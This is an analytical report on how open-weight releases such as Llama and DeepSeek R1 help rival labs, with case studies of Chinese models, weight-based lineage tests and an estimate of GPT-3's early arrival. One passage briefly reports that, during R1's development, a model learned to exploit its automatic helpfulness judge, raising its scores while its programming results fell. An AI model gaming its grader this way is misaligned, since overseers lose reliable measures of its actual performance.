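A strong model can also help a lab prepare training data that the model didn't write. For some of R1's reasoning problems, no simple rule could check the answer, so DeepSeek gave an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, the correct answer and had it judge R1's attempt. DeepSeek also used V3 to compare pairs of answers to everyday requests. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score, which left 66,000 for training an automatic judge of helpfulness.

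Alibaba used a model to select training problems, according to its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). An early version of its largest image-and-text model attempted each problem 16 times, and engineers discarded any problem it never solved. A model gets no useful signal from such problems, so discarding them saves computation later. About 30,000 problems remained. Both companies used their own models, but a lab without a good one could use a published model for the same jobs and spend less on human graders.

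Grading requires only a model's text output, so a lab could use a paid API. But a lab that holds the weights can run as many queries as its chips can process, without per-token fees or a provider's caps and logs. API access can also be difficult in some countries. DeepSeek copied OpenAI's published scores for o1 instead of testing the model, and says it did so because the o1 API is hard to access in mainland China. Labs can get around such barriers, however, if Anthropic is right to accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs.

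### Experimenting on the model

Researchers can examine a released model, change it and measure the effect, so a lab can test a new training method without first training its own model. DeepSeek did this with Alibaba's models. One of its tests started from Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so the model could not have picked up o1-style reasoning from its training text. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024 to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, and DeepSeek could attribute the improvement to its method.

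Miller and colleagues read 258 research papers that needed access to model weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorted what the researchers did into eight types of activity. Five were possible only with weights, and two others, fine-tuning and studying a model's internal workings, mostly needed them. Only prompting (giving the model inputs and studying its outputs) worked equally well with a closed model. Researchers at Chinese organizations contributed to 38 percent of the papers that needed weights.

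The study shows what researchers can do with weights but does not measure how much sooner anyone built a better model as a result. It covers published papers from 2019 to 2024, most of them with academic authors, and provides little evidence about experiments inside companies. An earlier publication from the same research centre, Georgetown University's CSET, says that open models may help adversaries keep pace in certain areas of AI research. That seems likely for universities and small labs. The effect on leading labs could come later, as academic findings and trained researchers reach them.

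### Sharing software

Training and serving a large model require software that splits the work across many chips. When a model becomes popular, outside programmers write faster code for its architecture and fix errors. A rival lab that adopts the same architecture can use this code for its own model, even if it trained all the weights itself. This saves engineering time and makes the lab's model easier for customers to install.

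Faster serving software also speeds up reinforcement learning, because much of the training time goes to generating answers to be scored. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, with reinforcement learning alone, and each round produced 8,192 answers, some tens of thousands of tokens long. If better software halves the time needed to generate them, the lab can do more training in the same week.

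Releases usually come with code for running the model, as Miller and colleagues point out, and DeepSeek published such code for R1. Developers can publish code without weights, but outside programmers have less reason to improve code for a model they can't download, and no easy way to test it. Chip makers also need weights to measure how fast a chip runs a particular model, which was one of the uses that required weights in the CSET study. A Chinese chip company can use an American model for this.

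### Showing that something works

A lab may hesitate to spend heavily on an idea that could fail. Once a competitor has made it work, the risk falls and more labs try. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

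DeepMind published its detailed AlphaFold 2 paper on the same day that RoseTTAFold appeared, so the RoseTTAFold team had done its work without the paper. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of o1, which OpenAI had released without its weights. In both cases, the announcement was enough to set others to work. Publishing weights may add some confidence because outsiders can check the developer's claims, but they can do much of that checking through a paid interface too.

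The labs best placed to act on such a demonstration already have the staff and chips to attempt it. A university that learns a method works on 500 chips can't try it at that scale without the chips.

Open releases also put pressure on other companies to publish their models. Baidu's chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models in China, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Epoch AI says that Baidu cited DeepSeek as a motive. Other labs could then download the Ernie models and build on them. An American release could likewise lead a Chinese company to publish a model, but the time other labs saved by building on that model would be hard to trace back to the American release.

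### How far a lab with a tenth of the computation can get

In an article, Epoch AI examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up with them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch considers three ways the poorer labs could make up the difference.

Labs with fewer chips could try to catch up by inventing better methods. DeepSeek has invented several, and a shortage of chips gives labs a reason to use them more efficiently. But richer labs can test more ideas and pay researchers more, and Epoch thinks they are more likely to innovate faster. Poorer labs could also copy methods, but Epoch doubts that this closes a tenfold gap, partly because the leaders can copy too, especially from open models. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three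 months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep advancing during that time.

Epoch's author finds the third way, training on the outputs of stronger models, the most promising. He guesses that it lets a lab reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. If it took a quarter of the computation, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computation could perform as if it had 40 percent of the leader's. The reduction can be much greater for a single narrow skill.

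The evidence for how much distillation saves is thin, as the author acknowledges. Models distilled from R1 suggest that it cuts pre-training computation several-fold for science questions and more than a hundredfold for mathematics, a suspiciously wide spread. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. These comparisons measure savings in pre-training computation, training text and model size respectively, so they don't give one reliable number.

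Epoch's estimate is an imperfect guide to how much time a release saves. It covers stronger models in general, including closed ones that a lab can reach only through an interface, and most of the benefit comes from the text these models produce, so it can't be used to estimate what open weights add. It also focuses on the gap between labs, so it discounts any method that helps both sides equally, even though such a method can still help the rival get its next model sooner.

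### What a release leaves out

A lab that downloads a model does not get the chips used to train it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and anyone repeating that run in the same time would need similar hardware. NTIA expected open weights to make little difference to competition among developers of advanced models, because limited access to computation and other resources would still hold most of them back.

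Developers usually don't release the training data they have collected and cleaned. DeepSeek removed about six million texts in mathematics alone to keep test questions out of R1's training. R1's weights reflect that work, but a lab that wants to pre-train a new model has to collect and clean its own text.

A lab that wants to improve on the published model also needs a system for reinforcement learning, with tasks for the model to attempt, programs to check the answers and software to run thousands of attempts at once. Epoch AI expects labs will still have to build this system themselves, no matter how much they learn from other models' outputs, because developing reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually takes large-scale trial and error.

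Experience is harder to list but may matter as much. During R1's development, a model learned to exploit the automatic judge of helpfulness, and its scores from the judge kept rising while its results in programming contests fell. Engineers who watched only the judge's scores would have thought training was going well. DeepSeek describes the problem in its paper, so other labs know to look for it, but a team that has never managed a large training run will probably take longer to notice and fix such problems.

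### Which savings depend on the weights

If the developer would otherwise have sold access to the model and published the same paper, the rival could still have copied the recipe, trained on the model's text and learned that the method worked. With the weights, the rival can also train the model further, change its size, distil from its full output probabilities and study its internals. It can use the model without limits or monitoring too, which matters more to a lab that can't open an account.

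| Channel | What is saved | Who gains most | Are open weights necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training, enlarging or pruning | Pre-training computation and the wait for chips | Labs without an equally good base model | Yes, apart from limited fine-tuning through some APIs |
| Architecture | Design experiments | Labs training their first large model | No, if the developer describes it in a paper |
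| Training recipe | Failed runs and staff time | Labs with enough chips to use it | No, and weights alone don't reveal it |
| Distillation from text | Training computation and human-written examples | Labs with limited computation that want smaller models | No, if the rival can use a paid interface |
| Distillation from full probabilities | Teaching data and training steps | Labs that can run the teacher and use the same tokens | Yes, for most leading models |
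| Grading and filtering data | Human graders and wasted computation | Labs without a strong model of their own | No, but they remove limits on use |
| Research on the model | The cost of training test models | Universities and small labs | Yes, except for prompting |
| Shared software | Engineering time | Start-ups and chip makers | No, but outsiders improve it more readily when they can run the model |
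| Proof that a method works | Hesitation and some failed experiments | Labs with the staff and chips to follow | No |
| Pressure on others to publish | Whatever the further releases save | Labs that build on those releases | Mostly, since the pressure comes from open competitors |

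## Finding out what a rival took from a release: Chinese labs and Llama

People say a lab "built on" Llama whether it trained Llama's weights further or copied only its design, so the phrase is little help in estimating how much time Meta saved the lab. For each model, an analyst has to find out whether the lab started from another model's weights or trained its own from scratch, and then what else it borrowed.

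### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Press claims are usually the weakest evidence, because most reporters depend on interviews or forum posts and don't examine a model's files. They are still useful for finding cases to check.

A lab's staff know what it did but may have reasons to slant their account. A lab that admits to starting from Llama's weights gives up some of the credit for its model, so the admission is probably true. A lab gives up no credit by denying it, so a denial needs support from other evidence. Many developers give no account. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing weights, come with no information about what they were built from. The site lets developers name the model they started from but doesn't require it, and nobody verifies the answer.

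Once a lab publishes its weights, anyone can inspect the architecture. The weights come in blocks called tensors, each with a name and fixed dimensions. If the names and dimensions match Llama's, the lab may well have copied the design. But a match doesn't show whether the lab also used Llama's weights, because it could have trained the same design from scratch.

A technical report is also a statement by the lab, but a far more specific one. It typically gives the architecture, vocabulary and amount of training text. Outsiders can check some of these details against the published files, but they usually can't verify the training data. The strongest evidence of whether one model was built from another comes from statistical tests on the weights, which don't rely on anyone's account.

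### The dispute over Yi-34B

In November 2023 a model called Yi-34B topped a leaderboard for open models. Its developer, the Chinese start-up 01.AI, was eight months old and valued at $1 billion. The company's founder, the investor and technologist Kai-Fu Lee, presented the model as an alternative to Llama.

The same month, a Hugging Face user asked 01.AI to rename two components of the model. 01.AI had not used Meta's names for them, so other people's programs for Llama 2 didn't work with Yi. The names have no effect on what a model does, but a program that looks for a layer called "layer_one" won't find it if it's called "layer_1". Some media outlets nevertheless took the request as evidence that 01.AI had concealed a connection with Llama.

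On February 21, 2024, the New York Times published an article, also carried by The Japan Times, arguing that China's effort to lead in AI relied on American technology. The Times claimed that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama, and that Lee's company "then built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data". Most readers would probably take this to mean that 01.AI had downloaded Llama's weights and trained them further. Lee answered that his company had followed standard industry practices.

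EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open models of its own, defended Lee in a blog post. It argued that the Times had misread the renaming request, and that all modern language models use much the same architecture. Llama 2 differs from the original Transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017, in only a few parts, and Meta invented none of them:

- Noam Shazeer of Google Brain introduced SwiGLU, a function inside each layer that slightly improves quality, in 2020.
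- Researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, introduced rotary position embeddings, which help a model keep track of word order, in 2021.
- Several groups, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia, proposed pre-normalization, a reordering of steps that makes training more reliable.
- Google researchers published grouped-query attention, which makes a model cheaper to run, in 2023.

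Since all of this was public, EleutherAI concluded that Llama 2 had given 01.AI no innovation it couldn't have gotten elsewhere. Meta disclosed almost nothing about its training data, which EleutherAI considers the main reason models differ, and it didn't release its training code. 01.AI therefore had to assemble its own training text and build its own training system. EleutherAI thinks Yi owes no more to Llama 2 than to other earlier models, including PaLM, which Google never released.

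Two weeks after the Times article, 01.AI published its technical report, *Yi* (2024). In it, the company says it pre-trained its models from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. It also acknowledges that the code is "based on LLaMA's implementation" and lists the changes. For example, 01.AI used grouped-query attention in both the 6-billion and 34-billion-parameter Yi models, while Llama 2 uses it only in its largest version. Yi's vocabulary has 64,000 tokens, twice as many as Llama's.

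These differences make it unlikely, but not impossible, that 01.AI built Yi from Llama's weights. To turn Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model into Yi-6B, for instance, 01.AI would have had to replace the vocabulary and reshape some of the tensors in every layer, which engineers can do. The report also came out after the accusation, when 01.AI had good reason to stress its own work. EleutherAI itself suggests that the bad press may explain why the report emphasizes data so heavily.

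The Times was right that some of Yi's technology came from Llama, but the evidence indicates only that 01.AI borrowed a design and the code that implements it. Anyone who took the article to mean that 01.AI started from Meta's weights would greatly overestimate how much computation Llama saved the company.

Despite EleutherAI's argument, Llama may still have saved 01.AI some work. Every part of the design was public, but Meta had shown that the parts worked together in a large model and had published working code. 01.AI, then only eight months old, could start from that combination instead of having to find one. It still did some design work, since the Yi report mentions extensive preliminary experiments on architecture. EleutherAI also acknowledges that Llama had become the standard for open-model software, which put developers who departed from it at a disadvantage. By following Llama,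 01.AI could expect most of that software to work with its own models after small changes.

### The Chinese adaptations of Llama

Chinese models clearly derived from Llama's weights appeared within two months of the weights' release. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, April 2023) describes loading Meta's weights and training them to handle Chinese. The original model could understand some Chinese but wrote it poorly. Its vocabulary covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and it had to split each of the others into three or four pieces.

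The researchers added about 20,000 Chinese tokens to the vocabulary, which cut one 28-character sample sentence from 35 tokens to 16. They then continued pre-training on 20 to 120 gigabytes of text using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small additional matrices alongside them. They trained only about 2 to 6 percent of the parameters and used at most 48 Nvidia A40 chips.

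By comparison, the start-up Baichuan trained its Baichuan 2 models from scratch on 1,024 A800s, a more powerful chip (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023, *Baichuan 2*). The adapted models were much cheaper but also much weaker in Chinese. The table gives the scores Baichuan reported for four 13-billion-parameter models on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and MMLU, a similar test in English.

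| Model | Origin of the weights | C-Eval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, from scratch | 28.5 | 46.3 |
| Chinese Alpaca Plus | Llama, with further training | 38.8 | 43.9 |
| Baichuan 1 | Baichuan | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan, from scratch | 58.1 | 59.2 |

The further training raised Llama's Chinese score by about ten points and slightly lowered its English one. The resulting model still scored well below the models Baichuan had trained itself. Baichuan had an interest in this comparison, but the gap is wide. Starting from Llama's weights in 2023 was a quick way to get a usable Chinese model, but the people who did so with a few dozen chips did not get one of China's best.

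Besides Llama, Cui and colleagues used another American model, ChatGPT. They collected some of their fine-tuning examples by sending it requests through OpenAI's paid interface. An analyst who attributed all of their models' abilities to Llama's weights would overlook what the models had learned from ChatGPT, which is closed.

### Baichuan and Qwen

Yang and colleagues trained Baichuan 2 on 2.6 trillion tokens and built a vocabulary of about 126,000 tokens from their own data. Their architecture shares many parts with Llama's, including SwiGLU, but they credit the papers that introduced those parts. The 7-billion-parameter version uses rotary position embeddings, as Llama does, but the 13-billion-parameter version uses a different method, ALiBi, which makes it harder to describe as a copy of Llama. They did use xFormers, a Meta library that speeds up part of the calculation. Because xFormers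 came from a separate Meta project, an estimate of what Llama's weights contributed shouldn't include it.

Alibaba was more open about what it took from Llama. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) says the team adopted Llama's approach to training and then modified it. They pre-trained the Qwen models on up to 3 trillion tokens of their own data. They started with a vocabulary that OpenAI had published for its own models and added Chinese characters and words, which brought it to about 152,000 tokens.

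However, the Alibaba team's list of modifications includes rotary position embeddings, pre-normalization and SwiGLU, all of which Llama already had, according to Cui and colleagues' description of it. Perhaps the team meant changes to the original Transformer, but a reader who counted them as changes to Llama would underestimate how similar Qwen was to Llama.

The smaller models show that a matching architecture reveals little about lineage. Baichuan 2-7B, Qwen-7B and Yi-6B all have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, like Llama's 7-billion-parameter model, so their developers clearly worked from a common template. But each company made its own vocabulary and collected its own training text, and the results differ greatly from Llama's. In Baichuan's tests, Baichuan 2-7B scored 54.0 on C-Eval, a Chinese-language test, compared with 28.9 for Llama 2-7B. It also led on MMLU, an English test, by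 54.2 to 45.7. This supports EleutherAI's view that data matters more than architecture, although Baichuan also trained its model on more text than Meta used for the original Llama.

The resemblance continued in later models. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, compares code for several of them. Alibaba's Qwen2, from 2024, differs from Llama by one added term in the attention calculation, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. The French company Mistral's model differs by a limit on which earlier tokens the calculation can use, so Chinese labs were not alone in following Llama closely. According to the study, two changed lines of code can matter a great deal in training, and the models also differ in data and scale. Counting shared lines of code is therefore a poor way to measure how much one developer gained from another.

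### Signs of greater dependence

Nover writes in *China worries about falling behind on AI* that researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit lab, reportedly warned Premier Li Qiang that China was far behind the United States. They described "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" and said researchers depended on open models such as Llama. They had little to gain from exaggerating American help, unless they hoped for more government support. But the account is second-hand, and depending on Llama could mean training its weights, using its code or only running experiments on it.

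Meinhardt and colleagues are similarly broad, writing that many labs first built on top of the "Llama model and its architecture". Their brief links to Cui and colleagues' project, which used Llama's weights, and to an article about the similarity between the architectures of Kai-Fu Lee's model and Llama. They add that China's best models did not rely on American-trained ones for long.

These accounts are compatible with the companies' technical reports. A university group with a few dozen chips could not pre-train a large model, so it adapted Llama. Alibaba and Baichuan could pre-train their own models, so they took ideas and code from Llama. If most Chinese labs were small, many would have depended on Llama's weights even though the leading companies did not use them for their main models.

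Military researchers also used the weights. The Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (November 2024) on ChatBIT, a tool that six researchers had described in a paper that June. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions on military subjects and to help gather and process intelligence. Reuters calls the model Llama 2 but gives the release date of the first Llama, so it isn't clear which generation they used.

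The researchers' paper is good evidence that they used Llama, since they had no obvious reason to falsely claim that a military tool was built on an American model. There is much less evidence about what they gained. They wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether the tool had been put into service. Reuters could not confirm its abilities. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean", and she questioned what it could achieve. Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, and the small number of records may matter less than she implied, because fine-tuning normally uses far less data than pre-training.

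Meta said that any use by the PLA was unauthorized, but it had few ways to enforce its terms. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper from the state aircraft maker AVIC on using Llama 2 to train electronic warfare strategies, and another on using Llama to help police process data.

All of this is evidence of an access gain, and it has little bearing on how quickly Chinese companies learned to train large models. Even the access gain may be small, because by June 2024 the military researchers could have downloaded Qwen-14B, which Alibaba had published the previous September. In Alibaba's tests, Qwen-14B scored 72.1 on C-Eval, compared with 41.4 for Llama 2-13B. The researchers may have used Llama because they started before Qwen came out, or because they knew Llama better.

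### Testing the weights for common descent

If a lab's account is in doubt, its published weights can often settle the question of lineage. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed tests that compare two models directly. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption the tests try to reject, is that the two models started from separate sets of random weights. If A and B stand for the weights of the two models, the hypothesis is

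H₀: A and B are statistically independent

Two models count as independent, even if they learned from the same text, unless one started from the other's weights or both started from a common ancestor's.

The tests rely on the fact that the hidden units in a neural network layer can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the layer's output. Each layer contains thousands of these units. A unit multiplies the layer's input by its own row of weights, adds up the results and passes the total on through a second set of weights. If an engineer swaps units 1 and 2 and moves all their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the layer adds up the same contributions in a different order.

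The position of a unit is therefore arbitrary. The starting weights are drawn at random without regard to position, and the usual training algorithms treat all positions alike. If two labs train models separately, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than it is to resemble unit 4,000. But fine-tuning adjusts the units without moving them, so unit 17 of a fine-tuned model will usually still resemble unit 17 of the original.

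The main test on the weights has four steps:

1. Take the same tensor from both models, with one row of incoming weights for each hidden unit.
2. Calculate how similar every row in one model is to every row in the other, and pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the pairs follow the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2, and so on.
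4. Convert the result to a p-value, which is the probability of an agreement at least this strong between independently trained models, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If n is the number of units and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units, it is

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In a hypothetical layer with only four units, if the units of a suspected descendant match the original's in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, every d is zero and r is 1. If they match in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the values of d are 2, 1, 1 and 2 (ignoring signs), their squares add up to 10, and r = 1 − 60/60 = 0.

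Perfect order among four units would be weak evidence, because it happens by chance once in 24 cases. With ten units the chance is about one in 3.6 million, and real layers have thousands of units.

Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. The set included six separately trained base models and fine-tuned versions of them. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all of them. For Llama 2 and four of its descendants, the p-values were below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. For Llama 2 and four unrelated models, the test on the weights gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.60, which are ordinary for independent models. Because all the models shared an architecture, matching tensors alone would have linked the unrelated pairs too.

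The researchers also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the starting weights and the order of the text. The test on the weights found no link between them. This matters for Chinese models because every lab collects much of the same text from the web, and a less careful test might wrongly show common descent as a result. Comparing models' outputs is less reliable. By one measure, Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of the unrelated first Llama than to those of CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2.

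The test also linked Llama 2 to a descendant that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used for Llama 2 itself. If 01.AI had secretly started from Llama and trained it on Yi's 3.1 trillion tokens, that would be about four times as much further training, so this result doesn't guarantee that the test would work in that case.

A developer can defeat the simple test by shuffling the hidden units before publishing the model. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. In Llama-style models, each hidden unit has two rows of incoming weights, stored in separate tensors, and they reason that nobody can shuffle one tensor without shuffling the other in the same way. They pair one model's units with the other's twice, once with each tensor, using the values that the units produce on sample text, and check whether the two pairings agree. If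 the models are unrelated, the pairings should agree only by chance.

This test also works on models with different architectures. It identified which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1-8B when it made the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, although they were as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

The tests have already helped to resolve doubts about one model's origin by confirming that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B. Analysts could apply them to Yi-34B, Qwen or Baichuan 2, since their developers published the weights.

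A positive result doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing weight-based methods fail in many lineage cases and proposes a new one. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool makes checking easier by reading only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model, instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes of a typical 7-billion-parameter one. It gives a probability with each verdict, and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

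### Testing a model through its answers

Some Chinese companies sell access to models without publishing the weights, so outsiders can't compare the tensors. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test such models without the weights. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training.

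A developer can test whether a suspect model descends from its own if it recorded the order in which its model saw the training text. The developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to passages from that text. If later passages tend to get higher probabilities, the suspect probably descends from the original. An independent model could not have learned the order, because the developer shuffled the text at random.

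The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases the p-value was at most one in 100 million. A version of the test works even if the paid service returns only text, without probabilities. They also tried to identify a model from its writing alone. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens, while another needed only a few hundred but required the developer to retrain copies of its own model on reshuffled data.

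For Llama, only Meta could easily run these tests, since it hasn't published its training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer in this position could disclose the order of a small part of that data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### What the tests can't detect

If a lab trains a model from random weights on Llama's outputs, Zhu and colleagues' tests classify the model as independent, which is correct by their definition. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested only models that started from the original's weights, so their results don't show whether the method could detect training on outputs alone. To detect distillation of a closed model, investigators need other evidence, such as the provider's logs showing who sent unusual numbers of requests.

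Learning from papers is even harder to detect. 01.AI fine-tuned Yi on fewer than 10,000 carefully checked examples, and its report credits an earlier published method, LIMA, for part of the approach. That method might have saved 01.AI weeks of failed experiments, but nobody could tell from the weights. A finding that a model is "independent" therefore rules out only the reuse of weights. The lab may still have copied the architecture, learned from the released model's answers or read the developer's papers.

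### What each model took from Llama

The last column rates the evidence for what the developers took, not how much they gained from it.

| Model | Date | What its developers took from Llama | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca | April 2023 | Weights, architecture and the original vocabulary | Strong: Cui and colleagues describe starting from Meta's weights |
| Baichuan 2 | September 2023 | No weights; many of the same published design parts | Fairly strong: a detailed company report, a different vocabulary and, in the 13B version, a different position method |
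| Qwen | September 2023 | Architecture and training approach, no weights | Fairly strong: Alibaba acknowledges the debt and reports its own pre-training |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | Architecture and model code, apparently no weights | Fairly strong: EleutherAI's analysis and the company's report, which came after the accusation |
| ChatBIT | June 2024 | Weights of a 13B model | Fairly strong for the use of Llama, through Pomfret and Pang's account of the paper; weak for what the tool can do |

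## Estimating the date without the release from trends and expert judgement

Once an analyst knows what a lab took from a release, the main unknown is T₀, the date on which the lab would have reached the capability anyway. One way to estimate it is to reconstruct the forecast that a well-informed person would have made the day before the release:

1. Choose something measurable that goes with the capability, such as training computation, and plot it using only models from before the release.
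2. Extend the trend to the level in question and read off the date.
3. Ask informed people when they would have expected that level.
4. Average the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable ones, and subtract the actual date.

Developers have increased training computation by a roughly constant factor each year, so analysts measure its growth in powers of ten. If a model used R times as much computation as the trend for its date, and the trend rises by g powers of ten a year, the model came early by

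12 × log₁₀(R) / g months

With g = 0.8, which is a 6.3-fold increase each year, a model that used ten times the trend's computation came 15 months early.

This calculation gives only the date when the field as a whole would have reached that level. A particular rival might have reached it sooner or much later, so the analyst still needs to judge the rival separately.

### How early GPT-3 came

The fullest published example is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study of GPT-3 that Ben Cottier mostly carried out in 2022. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Cottier spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine models and consulted around 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

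He made three estimates of when people would have expected a model like GPT-3, based on what they knew just before it appeared. For the first, he extended the average trend in training computation to GPT-3's level, about 3 × 10²³ operations. The resulting date depended heavily on which models he included, so he took five readings and weighted them.

| Trend extended | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
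|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent large-scale era only | 9 | 0.2 |
| All AI models, whole deep learning era | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large models only | 22 | 0.1 |
| All AI models, recent large-scale era only | 75 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is about 25 months, which puts the expected date in June 2022. The 75-month figure has a tenth of the weight but contributes almost a third of the total, and without it the average would be 19 months. Cottier gave the 25-month estimate a weight of only 30 percent in his final answer because it describes typical models, and people following the field would have expected the most expensive model at the time to be well ahead of those.

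Cottier's next estimate allowed for the fact that models with about ten times the trend's computation, such as Meena from January 2020, were fairly common. He looked up when the language-model trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computation and found late July 2020, only 2 months after GPT-3 appeared. He considered this method less rigorous but closer to what he wanted to know, and gave it 50 percent of the weight.

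The remaining 20 percent went to a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab and thought GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". Cottier entered this as 12 months but acknowledged that the remark wasn't directly about when people had expected GPT-3.

Combining the three gives

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

Cottier concluded that GPT-3 appeared about 11 months early, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months. He thinks this was most likely because OpenAI was willing to spend more on computation than other leading labs were at the time.

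The result depends a good deal on the weights. If Cottier had given the average trend 50 percent and the outlier method 30 percent, the result would have been 15 or 16 months.

### Why the interval is too narrow

The interval of 5 to 17 months leaves out two of the three estimates that went into it, 2 months and 25 months. Cottier himself says that it should probably be wider. He gave each estimate a margin of 10 months either way and combined them as if their errors were unrelated. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the combined margin is

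10 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 6 months

which reproduces his interval. But the average-trend and outlier estimates use the same data and the same kind of trend line, so if one is too late the other probably is too. If their errors always moved together, the combined margin would be about 8 months and the interval 3 to 19.

The 10-month margin is also doubtful. Cottier took it from the standard deviation of the trend readings, excluding the 75-month one, but treated it as a 90 percent margin. In a normal distribution, one standard deviation either side of the average covers only about 68 percent of cases, and covering 90 percent takes about 1.64. With this correction as well, the interval runs from about 3 months late to 25 months early. The central figure of 11 months is still a reasonable guess, but the data do not rule out that GPT-3 arrived on schedule.

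### From an early arrival to time saved

Cottier separately estimated how much knowledge of GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at DeepMind and at Google's own AI labs. His best guess is six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months.

He started with the 11 months and adjusted that figure by intuition. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. The computation trend also didn't fully reflect leading labs' growing interest in pre-trained language models since 2018, when OpenAI published its first GPT and Google published BERT. Both points suggested that Google and DeepMind would have moved sooner than the trend implied, so he lowered the estimate. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about the two companies' plans.

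There is some evidence that GPT-3 had an effect. Cottier argues that DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data they needed, and lacked only the insight that larger language models would be so useful and improve so predictably. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on DeepMind's Gopher model, told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". But Irving also said that colleagues had started to scale up language models for safety research soon after he joined in October 2019, months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. Irving is also the researcher who suggested a year, so his opinion influenced the estimate twice.

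Cottier couldn't separate three ways in which the other labs might have learned about GPT-3:

- **Inside knowledge.** He guesses that OpenAI finished training the model around October 2019, seven months before the announcement, and he suspects that information sometimes leaks between labs.
- **The paper.** OpenAI published it on May 28, 2020, in a deliberately dull style and without the usual blog post.
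- **Later publicity.** Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their eventual peak until July 11. They peaked in the week of July 19, after early users had shown on Twitter that the model could write working software.

Irving didn't say which of these he meant, but the answer would matter to a developer deciding what to withhold. Delaying the paper would have gained OpenAI little if DeepMind acted on inside knowledge. If DeepMind acted on the publicity, limiting early users' access might have gained OpenAI more.

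The dates of later models can't establish how much the announcement of GPT-3 sped up other labs. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the announcement. If Cottier's estimate of six months is right for DeepMind, Gopher would have been ready around June 2021 without the announcement, and his interval allows any date from January 2021 to June 2022. Nobody shared the weights of an equally good model until 23 months after the announcement, when Meta released OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it.

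### What carries over to a weight release

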